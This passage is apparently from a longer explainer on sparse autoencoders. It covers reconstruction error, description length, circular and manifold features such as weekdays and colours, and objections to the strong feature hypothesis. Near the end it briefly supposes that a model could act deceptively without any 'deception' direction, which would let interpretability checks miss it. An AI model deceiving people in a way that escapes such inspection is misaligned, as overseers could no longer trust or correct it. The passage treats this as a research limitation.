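As dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity, the linearly predictable error shrank. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant fraction of the total variance, even when the number of latents rose by several orders of magnitude. If this continues, larger dictionaries will keep finding missing concepts but won't remove the nonlinear error. Extrapolating both trends, Engels and colleagues also expect some linear error to remain at very large sizes. This remaining error could come from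 a dense component that SAEs never learn to reconstruct, so the linear error may not be due only to missing concepts.

Further tests suggested that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered concepts than the linear error. An SAE trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed its input less accurately and learned less interpretable latents than one trained on the linear error. But both kinds of error worsened the language model's predictions in proportion to their size.

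The one-step encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear error. Replacing it with gradient pursuit, a slower search for a good code, reduced the error only slightly. Predicting part of the error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier components reduced it more.

Total reconstruction error is therefore a poor measure of how many concepts are missing. Only the error that disappears as dictionaries grow is good evidence that there are more concepts to find. The remaining error is a reason to doubt that these activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, or that SAEs can find the right sums, but the number of concepts could still be finite.

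### Choosing a size by counting bits

If the error never reaches zero, researchers need another way to decide when a dictionary is large enough. One option is minimum description length, which treats the SAE as a compression method. A sender can transmit a set of activation vectors, to within an agreed error, by sending the dictionary once and then a sparse code for each vector. The best dictionary is the one that minimizes the total length of the dictionary and the codes.

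Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a simple upper limit on the length of one sparse code:

bits ≤ K × (B + log₂ m)

Each active latent takes B bits to record its amount and log₂ m bits to identify it in the dictionary. A larger dictionary usually allows a smaller K, but each active latent then takes more bits to identify. The measure therefore depends on both dictionary size and sparsity. This matters because an SAE with the wrong K mixes concepts, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found.

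For a public SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and 65 active at a time, using 7 bits per amount, the limit is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 coordinates directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could also have a separate atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate 13,993 bits for this dictionary by multiplying the 7 bits by the 1,999 needed to identify the atom, but their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest code, though by a smaller margin, and it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods lose nothing.

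In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the dictionary's own length can determine which dictionary gives the shorter total description. Suppose all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes are equally common. With one atom per combination, identifying the right atom takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. With one atom per colour and one per shape, identifying both the colour and the shape takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 bits, which is the same. The second dictionary has six atoms instead of nine, so its total description is shorter. With 512 dimensions and 7 bits per coordinate, each atom takes 3,584 bits, so having three fewer atoms saves 10,752 bits.

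The answer depends on the coding scheme. The codes are equally long only if sender and receiver both know that every picture has exactly one colour and one shape. Otherwise, identifying two atoms from a list of six takes 2 × log₂ 6, or 5.17 bits per picture, which is 2 bits more than identifying one atom from a list of nine. The nine-atom dictionary would then give the shorter total description for any dataset of more than 5,376 pictures.

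Ayonrinde and colleagues used the same approach to decide when feature splitting is worthwhile. Suppose two concepts, A and B, are each present in 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each, or split them into three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". Splitting always lowers the average number of active latents, but it doesn't always shorten the code:

| How often A and B occur together | Bits per input with two latents | Bits per input with three latents |
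|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs, as expected by chance | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.94 | 0.69 |

A sparsity penalty would favour splitting in both cases, while description length favours it only when A and B usually occur together.

They also tried the method on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. Very sparse SAEs with many latents learned shapes close to whole digits from the dataset. SAEs with few latents and a high K learned small fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

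Compression alone doesn't make a code readable, since a short code might make sense only as a whole. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a person can understand each latent separately and combine the explanations. An SAE's decoder supports this because it only adds up the atoms.

Counting bits could in principle also reveal the true number of concepts. In May 2023, researchers at Anthropic created artificial data by projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions, then learned dictionaries of many sizes from it. They plotted reconstruction error against "total information", an estimate of the bits needed for both the dictionary and the codes. The curves turned back at the true number of atoms, an effect they called a "bounce". They wrote that a similar bounce in a real network would be significant evidence that there are real features to find.

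Later that year, Bricken and colleagues tried to use an information-based measure to guide their work on a real language model, but total information did not generally correlate with how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse the codes were. An SAE with hundreds of active latents and a low error could have less total information than a sparser one with a higher error. They relied instead on reading what the latents responded to, counting the live latents, measuring activation frequency and reconstruction error, and testing the method on toy models with known features.

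## Continuous concepts and finite lists of directions

Graded concepts such as angle, colour and time are the hardest case for a finite dictionary, because they can take any value within a range and no finite list has an atom for every value. A finite list could have an atom for every calendar date, since there are only 366.

A graded concept such as temperature fits a finite list of directions if the network stores it as the amount of one direction, with a larger amount for a higher temperature. This can't work for a cycle such as the days of the week, because a line from Monday to Sunday puts those two days far apart even though they are neighbours. A circle keeps all neighbouring days close together, but it needs two dimensions, which conflicts with the premise that each concept has one fixed direction.

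*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) explains why such shapes might be common. If each value of a concept has its own activation vector, and close values have close vectors, then the vectors form a shape with the same topology as the concept, such as a loop for a cycle or an open curve for a range. If the cosine similarity between vectors also falls as nearby values move apart, distances along the shape match distances within the concept. Researchers call these shapes feature manifolds.

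### Circles for days and months

The best-known examples come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions, reconstructed activation vectors from one group at a time and looked at the shapes these formed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle. The days and months did the same in Mistral 7B, a larger language model.

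Points in a plane could also represent two separate concepts, so Engels and colleagues defined when a feature counts as multi-dimensional. They call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. They suggest latitude and longitude as an example of the first kind of split and dog breeds as an example of the second. Real activations meet these definitions only to some degree, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents for irreducibility. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

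To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. They fitted a linear map from the activation vector at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They then moved that point to the position of another day and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

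The circle therefore encodes the day in the prompt, but the model may not compute the answer by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a month question into a sum, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. The model relied on the same 28 neurons in one layer for addition with months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. It also stores the sum on circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12.

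### Seven points or a continuous ring

A dictionary could represent the seven days with one atom each, so the circle challenges the premise that the set of concepts is finite only if the points between the days also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The phrase "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's vector for Monday towards Sunday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and reached a different conclusion. Times of day moved the vector by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push along a separate direction for time of day changed it by one to two hours.

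Uncertainty about the day didn't produce vectors in the gaps between days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed near the line for one of the two days. After the researchers removed the shift that each context gives to all seven days, the vectors from about 33,000 web page excerpts formed seven clusters.

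Weekdays are therefore weak evidence against a finite list of atoms. But they may be a poor test, since their names are discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave colour and other continuous concepts to future work.

### Other curves and surfaces

Several groups have found manifolds for concepts with many more values:

- *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reviews evidence that three mid-sized language models store whole numbers on a helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.
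- Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the number of characters in a line of text on a curved manifold, which it twists to estimate how much of the line is left.
- Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found colours on a bowl-shaped surface in Llama-3.1-8B, with hue running around it.
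- *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) maps language models' predictions about numerical quantities to manifolds. It notes that continuous scales are harder to identify in ordinary language.

Moving activations along these shapes gives better control over a model than moving them in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations from one value of a concept to another. The model's answers passed through the values in between when the activations followed a fitted curve, but jumped between values that weren't neighbours when they followed a straight line. For people's ages, the distance between two values along the curve correlated at 0.999 with the difference in the model's outputs, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distance.

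These experiments changed a late layer, close to the output. For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues found that the same kind of movement in an early layer produced sudden steps instead, so a smooth change in the output doesn't prove that the model represents intermediate values. They didn't run the early-layer test on ages.

In vision, the angle of a curve is a clearer case of a continuous concept. InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that each respond to curves at particular angles. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) showed in *Structuring Sparsity* that these neurons respond to different parts of a single manifold. As a curve turns through 360°, its activation vector traces a closed loop. A plain circle accounts for 59% of the variance along this loop. Two further components, which go around two and three times for each full turn of the curve, account for another 18% and 12%. Each component has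 its own plane, so a concept with one degree of freedom takes up at least six dimensions. The researchers also found manifolds for lighting and shadows in DINOv3, a more recent vision model.

### How many atoms a circle needs

Suppose activation vectors lie on a circle of radius 1 and a dictionary covers it with n evenly spaced atoms, only one of which can be active at a time. The worst case is a vector halfway between two atoms, at an angle of π/n from each. The best amount of either atom is cos(π/n), which leaves an error of

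sin(π/n).

Keeping this error below 10% takes 32 atoms, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. Halving the error takes about twice as many atoms, and no finite number removes it completely.

If two atoms can be active together, the problem disappears. Let d₁ and d₂ be perpendicular directions in the plane. For every angle θ, the vector is exactly

x = cos θ × d₁ + sin θ × d₂.

An SAE can't use negative amounts, so it needs four atoms, d₁, −d₁, d₂ and −d₂, with at most two active for any vector. Three atoms at 120° to one another would also be enough. A finite dictionary can thus represent infinitely many values without error, but K has to rise from 1 to 2.

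An L1 penalty still rewards extra atoms. With the four atoms above, the amounts add up to 4/π, or about 1.27, on average over the circle. With n evenly spaced atoms and the two nearest ones active, the average is

tan(π/n)/(π/n),

which is 1.05 for eight atoms and 1.006 for 24. The lowest possible value is 1, so almost all of the benefit comes from the first few extra atoms, but it never stops entirely. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a similar result for spheres of any dimension. If the L1 penalty isn't too strong, adding any new direction within the sphere's subspace to a set of perpendicular axes lowers the best achievable score, even though the axes alone can already represent every vector. The proof doesn't cover top-K SAEs.

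### Manifolds with more dimensions

The number of atoms rises steeply with dimension if too few can be active together. Suppose a concept's vectors fill a patch of a sphere in a subspace of q dimensions, and an SAE may use k atoms at a time for this concept. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that, when k is less than q, a relative error of ε requires at least

C × (1/ε)^((q − k)/k)

atoms, where C is a constant that depends on q, k and the size of the patch. When k reaches q, the q axes are enough if amounts can be negative, and 2q atoms are enough if they can't. The table assumes that C is 1.

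| Dimensions of the subspace (q) | Atoms active together (k) | Atoms for 10% error | Atoms for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 8 | 1 | 10 million | 10¹⁴ |
| 8 | 2 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 100 |

The circle calculation gives about three times as many atoms as the first row, so the constant affects the count, but much less than the exponent does. An eight-dimensional concept needs millions of atoms if only one is active at a time, but 16 if up to eight can be active together.

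A single curve is easier to cover than a sphere, even if it bends through many dimensions. If one atom must approximate each point, the number of atoms needed grows only in proportion to the curve's length divided by the permitted error. The loop that represents curve angles in InceptionV1 therefore needs far fewer atoms than a full sphere in six dimensions.

### How manifolds compete with rare concepts

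An SAE has a limited number of latents, and any that it spends on covering a common manifold are unavailable for rare concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this becomes a serious problem. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Training then amounts to dividing m latents among the features so as to minimize

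Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets and Lᵢ is the remaining loss when it is present.

For an ordinary feature with one direction and a fixed amount, the first latent removes most of the loss and further ones don't help. The best SAE therefore gives one latent to each of the m most common features. For a manifold, the loss may keep falling as latents are added. Michaud and colleagues assume that it falls as n^(−β), and that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). (Their α is thus 1 less than the α used above for the recovery principle.)

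If every feature is a manifold of this kind, the best division is one where an extra latent would help every feature equally. An extra latent for feature i lowers the total by an amount proportional to pᵢ × nᵢ^(−β−1), so nᵢ must be proportional to

i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)).

When β is greater than α, this falls slowly with i, and the number of features that get any latents grows in proportion to m. When β is less than α, it falls so quickly that the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of the latents however large the SAE is. The number of features found then grows only as

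m^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so using ten times as many latents recovers only about five times as many features.

One manifold can be enough to make an SAE find far fewer features than it has latents. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold with a very low β and gave every other feature a single direction. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because almost all the other latents went to the manifold.

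### Whether real SAEs waste latents on manifolds

The answer depends on α and β, and nobody knows either value for a real network. To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial manifolds. On a circle, the loss kept falling until the SAE had dozens of latents. On the surfaces of higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and β was only about 0.05 for six to eight dimensions.

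When the vectors also varied in length, from 0.5 to 2, the loss instead stopped falling at about 2q latents, the number needed to cover both directions of q axes. A likely reason is that these SAEs compare each reading with a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent is active within 26° of its direction for vectors of length 1, within 63° for vectors of length 2, and never for vectors of length 0.5. A latent therefore can't pick out a narrow range of angles at every length.

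Variation in length seems more realistic, since a concept can be present more or less strongly. Engels and colleagues observed it in GPT-2, where the circles were closer to cones. Michaud and colleagues consider this variation the strongest argument that manifolds don't waste many latents.

Their estimates of α are less helpful. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the frequency of latents fell with rank roughly as i^(−0.57) and i^(−0.74). They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the exponent is −(1+α), which gives an α between −0.43 and −0.26. Since β is positive, these figures would place the SAEs in the harmless regime. However, absorption and the covering of manifolds both distort latent frequencies, which makes them a poor guide to concept frequencies. A more speculative estimate, based on how quickly language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and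 0.34. An α in that range would be harmful if β were 0.05.

If many latents covered the same low-dimensional manifold, their directions would be almost identical. Michaud and colleagues found few latents with nearly identical directions in Gemma Scope. They found many more in an SAE for InceptionV1, though some of these could simply be duplicates. They leave open whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime.

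Even with varying lengths, a low K could force an SAE to cover manifolds piece by piece. Dalili and Mahdavi trained top-K SAEs on artificial features and counted the atoms that made up 90% of the contribution to each feature. With K = 64, a 16-dimensional feature involved about 32 atoms, but with K = 32, the number rose to 647. Four-dimensional features involved near eight atoms at both values of K. All of these counts except the 647 match the 2q rule. Concepts with many dimensions are another reason to avoid setting K too low.

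### Captured, shattered or diluted

Bhalla and colleagues define precisely what it means for an SAE to represent a manifold well. An SAE captures a manifold with precision ε if there is one fixed set S of latents, no larger than the dimension of the manifold's subspace, such that

‖x − Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

for every point x on the manifold, where the sum includes only the latents in S. The same few latents must therefore be enough for the whole manifold, with only their amounts changing from point to point. The definition is slightly too strict for ordinary SAEs, which need at least three latents for a circle around the origin because amounts can't be negative.

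The other possibility is tiling, where each latent covers one region of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms, shattering and dilution. When a colour circle is shattered, one latent responds to reds, another to greens and so on, with little overlap. When it is diluted, many latents with overlapping ranges are active at once, and no small group of them is enough to represent the circle.

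They first tested SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. Top-K SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. SAEs with fewer active latents broke manifolds into pieces and reused the same latents for unrelated manifolds, while those with more spread each manifold over too many latents.

They then trained five types of SAE on a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with between 64 and 256 active latents, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known manifold, they added latents one at a time, choosing each time the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the dimension of the manifold's subspace. The SAEs had therefore diluted the manifolds, using more extra latents than the ban on negative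 activations could explain. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

Tiling may also help explain why SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different atoms. If 32 atoms cover a circle evenly, rotating all of them by the same small angle gives a different dictionary with the same worst-case error, so each training run could learn a different one.

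A tiled dictionary still contains the manifold, but someone has to work out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues modelled how each latent's activity depends on that of every other latent. Latents that share a captured manifold tend to be active together, while those that shatter one tend not to be, so both kinds of dependence can reveal a group. The method recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, as well as a previously undescribed one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Similarity between atoms, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed to separate known groups, and this may be one reason they found so few multi-dimensional features.

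### A finite list of subspaces

These results suggest an amended premise, which Engels and colleagues call the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis. There is still a finite list of concepts, but each has its own subspace of one or more dimensions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) writes it for a list of G concepts. With the constant vector b included, the equation is

x ≈ b + Σ V_g z_g

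where the sum runs over the few concepts present in the input. The columns of V_g are perpendicular axes for the subspace of concept g, and z_g is a short list of amounts that gives the position within it. A concept with one axis is an ordinary atom. A whole colour circle counts as one concept with two axes, whatever the number of colours.

If concepts are subspaces, a finite set of directions can still be enough, because new values of a known concept need no new directions. For example, 10,000 concepts with three dimensions each need at most 30,000 axes. But the premise would be trivial if subspaces could be arbitrarily large, since a single concept with as many dimensions as the activation space could describe every activation vector. Evidence from vision suggests that concepts need only a few dimensions. Fel and colleagues trained a block-sparse featurizer, a variant of the SAE that switches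 whole blocks of directions on or off together, on DINOv3. Even when each block had 16 dimensions available, it used only two to four on average. Blocks of two to four dimensions also gave the shortest total description of the activations, shorter than an ordinary SAE gave.

The code is still sparse if K counts concepts instead of directions. Identifying 20 active three-dimensional concepts from a list of 10,000 takes about 205 bits, while identifying their 60 axes individually from a list of 30,000 takes about 620. But the conditions that guarantee recovery of the code don't become less strict. Dalili and Mahdavi use a version of the coherence condition in which μ is the largest cosine between any two directions from different subspaces. With a coherence of 1/48, the original condition allows at most about 24 active atoms for Gemma-2-2B. If axes from different three-dimensional concepts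 have cosines as high as 1/48, μ could be as high as 3/48, and the new version would guarantee recovery of only eight concepts, or 24 axes.

The linearity premise no longer includes the claim that each concept has a single direction. Contributions from different concepts still add up, and each still lies in a fixed subspace, so a linear map can recover its position within that subspace.

Recoverability changes the most when concepts are continuous. The uniqueness theorems rely on sets of active atoms that have only one atom in common, which identifies that atom. If two axes of a circle are almost always active together, the data can identify their plane but not the axes, because any rotation of the axes within the plane works equally well. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that their method, which also groups directions, recovers the right subspace for a single feature under ideal conditions, but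 they have no such proof for several features at once. On artificial sums of known manifolds, Fel and colleagues' blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each manifold, compared with about 53% for single latents of a top-K SAE.

On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi's method of grouping directions kept related values together better than ordinary SAEs did. A simple classifier could identify which weekday, colour or other member of a family was present 86% of the time from one group of six directions, compared with 69% from up to six latents of the best ordinary SAE. But the method's reconstructions preserved GPT-2's predictions slightly less well, and its groups were harder to describe in words. Descriptions written by a language model predicted the groups' activity with a score of 83%, compared with 86% to 88% for the latents of ordinary SAEs.

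## Whether the recovered directions are meaningful concepts

The fifth premise, meaningfulness, requires more than a plausible label for each latent. Saying that a latent represents Arabic script makes three claims: a person can describe what activates it, the description fits all its activations and not only the clearest examples, and the network uses it in a way that matches the description. One claim can hold without the others. For example, a latent might activate on every Arabic character and nothing else, even though no later part of the network uses its direction.

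### Criteria for a good decomposition

Bricken and colleagues proposed three criteria:

- Each latent has a description of when it is active, and the description makes sense on varied data, including artificial or unusual text.
- Changing the latent's amount has effects on later layers that a person can interpret and that fit the same description.
- Together, the latents account for a significant part of what the layer does, measured by how well the model still predicts text.

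"Towards Monosemanticity" examined a few latents in detail, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this latent. That share rises to 98% when the latent's activation is above 5. It falls to 25% when the latent is barely active, which is still about 190 times the background rate. In a sample of text, the latent did not activate on the Arabic prefix for "the" five times, and each time a different latent activated instead.

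To test whether the model used the latent, researchers set it to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held latents at a high value, the model wrote text that fitted the latents' descriptions. This is useful evidence because the SAE was trained only on the layer's activations, not on what the model did with them afterwards.

Bricken and colleagues had picked these latents because they were easy to analyse, so the team also rated a broader sample. One of the researchers scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activity. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis. Strong activity fitted the descriptions better than weak activity. The researchers suggest that some latents may lie at a slight angle to the correct directions, as would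 happen in an SAE with the wrong K.

On the third criterion, replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 latents kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, kept 94.5%. But these figures include the contribution of latents that nobody can describe. A stricter test would replace each latent's amount with the amount predicted from its description. Bricken and colleagues estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 latents on a single 4,096-token passage, at 2023 prices.

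### Latents from a network that has learned nothing

Text has structure of its own, which an SAE might find in the activations of any network, trained or not. To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained model, which kept the individual weights but destroyed their learned arrangement. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations.

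Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognizable kind of text, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find convincing descriptions for these. The researchers concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

In a less reassuring later test, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on randomly initialized versions of the Pythia language models and found that automated interpretability scores were about as good as for the trained versions.

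The two results are compatible. A random network still gives different tokens different vectors, so an SAE can find latents for single tokens, which are very easy to describe. A high description score is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the network learned. The experiments that change a latent and observe the effect are better evidence, because changing a latent in a random network would not be expected to have a sensible effect.

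### How far to trust a description

Language models now write most descriptions of latents and neurons. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the ways of checking them. The most common is simulation, in which a second model predicts a unit's activity from its description. An early project described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and scored the descriptions by simulation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only about 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may be due partly to the second model's skill at guessing patterns. Descriptions also tend to be too broad.

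A description also depends on the data used to write it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled 123 neurons of an image classifier twice, each time with a different collection of annotated pictures. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. Someone who had seen only one of the collections might have found its label convincing.

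Most descriptions of a unit cover what activates it and leave out how it affects the model's output. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the effect may be easier to describe, because the layer's effect on the prediction is almost a linear function of its activations, whereas its relation to the input passes through attention and a nonlinear step. A latent that is active in base64 text might therefore be easier to understand as a prediction that more base64 will follow. Feldhus and Kopf see a growing demand for tests that intervene on a unit and check whether the model's output changes as the description would suggest.

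### The strong feature hypothesis

The strong feature hypothesis holds that everything a network represents is a direction, and that each direction has a single meaning a person could understand on its own. Unless this is true, a catalogue of latents would not explain the whole model, even if every description in it were accurate. Few researchers would defend the hypothesis outright, but any plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one depends on it.

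A researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued against it in 2024, but didn't dispute the weaker claim that many concepts have directions.

One objection is that nobody can say what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" seems simple, but it could be a compound of all the breeds, and "greyhound" could be a separate concept or a variation on "dog". No fact about dogs settles this. A defender could answer that the uniqueness theorems identify atoms from the network's activations, without requiring us to decide which concepts are simple. The largest SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained had broad and narrow latents side by side. But on this defence, the atoms are whatever directions the network uses, and the theorems don't establish whether people have simple words for them.

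Some directions might also be internal variables that don't represent anything in the input. A computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter that doesn't correspond to anything in its input or output. If a network had a similar variable, someone who looked only at the texts that activated it might see no pattern and discard it as meaningless. They would need to understand the surrounding computation to make sense of it.

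The meaning of a latent may depend on which circuit uses it. In small Pythia models, some latents helped to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. This is a reason not to describe latents in isolation, but it doesn't count against the existence of the directions.

The most far-reaching objection is that a network can have knowledge that isn't represented anywhere in it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. Suppose a chess player chooses a move by consulting a mental picture of the board. The player still has to choose a move on the mental board, and at some point must process the position in the right way without consulting anything further. In a network, the rule that knights move in an L shape could be built into this kind of processing, with no direction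 that represents it.

AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, is a clearer case. Its network estimates how good a position is, and researchers can extract some of that knowledge. But if the program prefers one move because a search 200 moves deep gave it a better expected result, the preference comes from the search as a whole, and the reasons for it may not be stored anywhere, even though the decision is.

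Tacit knowledge would also change how to interpret gaps in a catalogue. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, although Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. A larger dictionary might contain the rest, but some boroughs may have no direction to find, because the model produces their names through computations spread over many parts of the network.

Goals raise the same problem. Many animals behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but this results from many separate behaviours, and the animal need not represent that aim internally. Similarly, a model could act deceptively without having a "deception" direction. Finding such a direction would still be informative, but its absence from a complete catalogue of the model's directions wouldn't show that the model is honest.

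### Replies to the objections

In the discussion of this case, one reader doubted that experiments could distinguish a network without linear representations from one whose directions people can't interpret. The critic answered that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't reduce to single directions would count against the hypothesis, and gave the circular features found in language models as an example. Broadening the definition of "feature" to include circles would rescue the hypothesis, as the amended premise about subspaces does, but each such change makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

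Another reader argued that directions should appear wherever a layer both combines concepts and makes decisions about them. Combining concepts is easier if each has its own subspace, and a yes-or-no decision defines one direction, perpendicular to the boundary between yes and no. This argument gives good reason to expect directions for concepts that many circuits share, but less reason to expect them for knowledge that a network uses in only one place.

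A third reply compared features to the holes that physicists use to describe electric current in some semiconductors. A hole is a missing electron, and treating it as a particle makes the material's behaviour much easier to predict. On this view, researchers can choose the most useful description without claiming that the network literally contains the parts they name. The critic didn't accept the comparison, arguing that what a mental representation means is a different kind of problem. Still, SAEs can be useful even if the strong feature hypothesis is false.

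The critic later wrote that the original title should have said the hypothesis was wrong, not only that it could be. By then the critic thought the regress in the chess example had probably always refuted versions in which every direction has a meaning people can understand. If a network understands a concept by activating a latent for it, something still has to explain how the latent detects the concept. The critic found a more modest version more defensible, though still doubtful. It treats directions as the network's main internal format and leaves their meaning open.

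The regress shows that a list of directions can't fully explain a network. It doesn't show which knowledge is tacit, and dangerous plans or intentions may well have directions that researchers can find. The objection is therefore strongest against arguments that a model lacks some property because no direction on the list represents it.

### Whether people could use a catalogue of millions

A true and complete catalogue might still be too large to be useful. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has 12 million latents in use, and reading their descriptions at ten seconds each would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. A reader could search for particular entries instead, but would have to know what to look for.

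The length of each explanation also matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present in a photograph. They then used an explanation based on those concepts to guess which of four categories an image classifier had chosen. A separate group saw ten example images for each category instead of concepts.

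| What participants saw | Present concepts they recognized | Median time per image | Correct guesses about the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images only | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With longer lists of concepts, participants took more time and missed more concepts, and they were no better at predicting the classifier's output. The concepts were barely more useful than the example images. Participants could also choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and were told that longer ones were more accurate. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64.

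These results limit K, the number of concepts in one explanation, and not M, the size of the catalogue, so a catalogue of a million concepts would be no obstacle if each explanation used ten of them. But by one estimate, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B needs 200 to 250 active latents per token, far more than 32, and a text of 1,000 tokens would then need at least 200,000 entries for that layer alone. Researchers would have to select the few latents that matter for a particular question, and could miss something important. However, the participants weren't experts, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers debugging a model may accept longer explanations.

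By 2026, researchers were also using AI agents for much of this reading, which can read far more entries than a person. People then have to trust the agent's selection and summary.

### SAE latents against simpler tools

If latents are meaningful concepts, they should be useful for practical tasks such as detecting harmful text. The natural comparison is with a linear probe trained on labelled examples. Feldhus and Kopf cite 2025 results from Smith and colleagues in which SAEs did worse than linear probes.

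A probe has a large advantage in such a test because it is trained on labeled examples to find the direction that best separates them. An SAE learns its latents without those labels, and feature absorption may keep the relevant latent from activating on some examples of the concept. The result is therefore a reason not to use latents to detect a concept that someone can already label, but it doesn't show that latents are meaningless.

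SAEs are more clearly useful for suggesting concepts that nobody has thought of, which probes can't do. The 2024 critic of the strong feature hypothesis later observed that people still found SAEs valuable for exploring and debugging models, although it was uncertain whether they were worth the cost of training.

### The return to neurons

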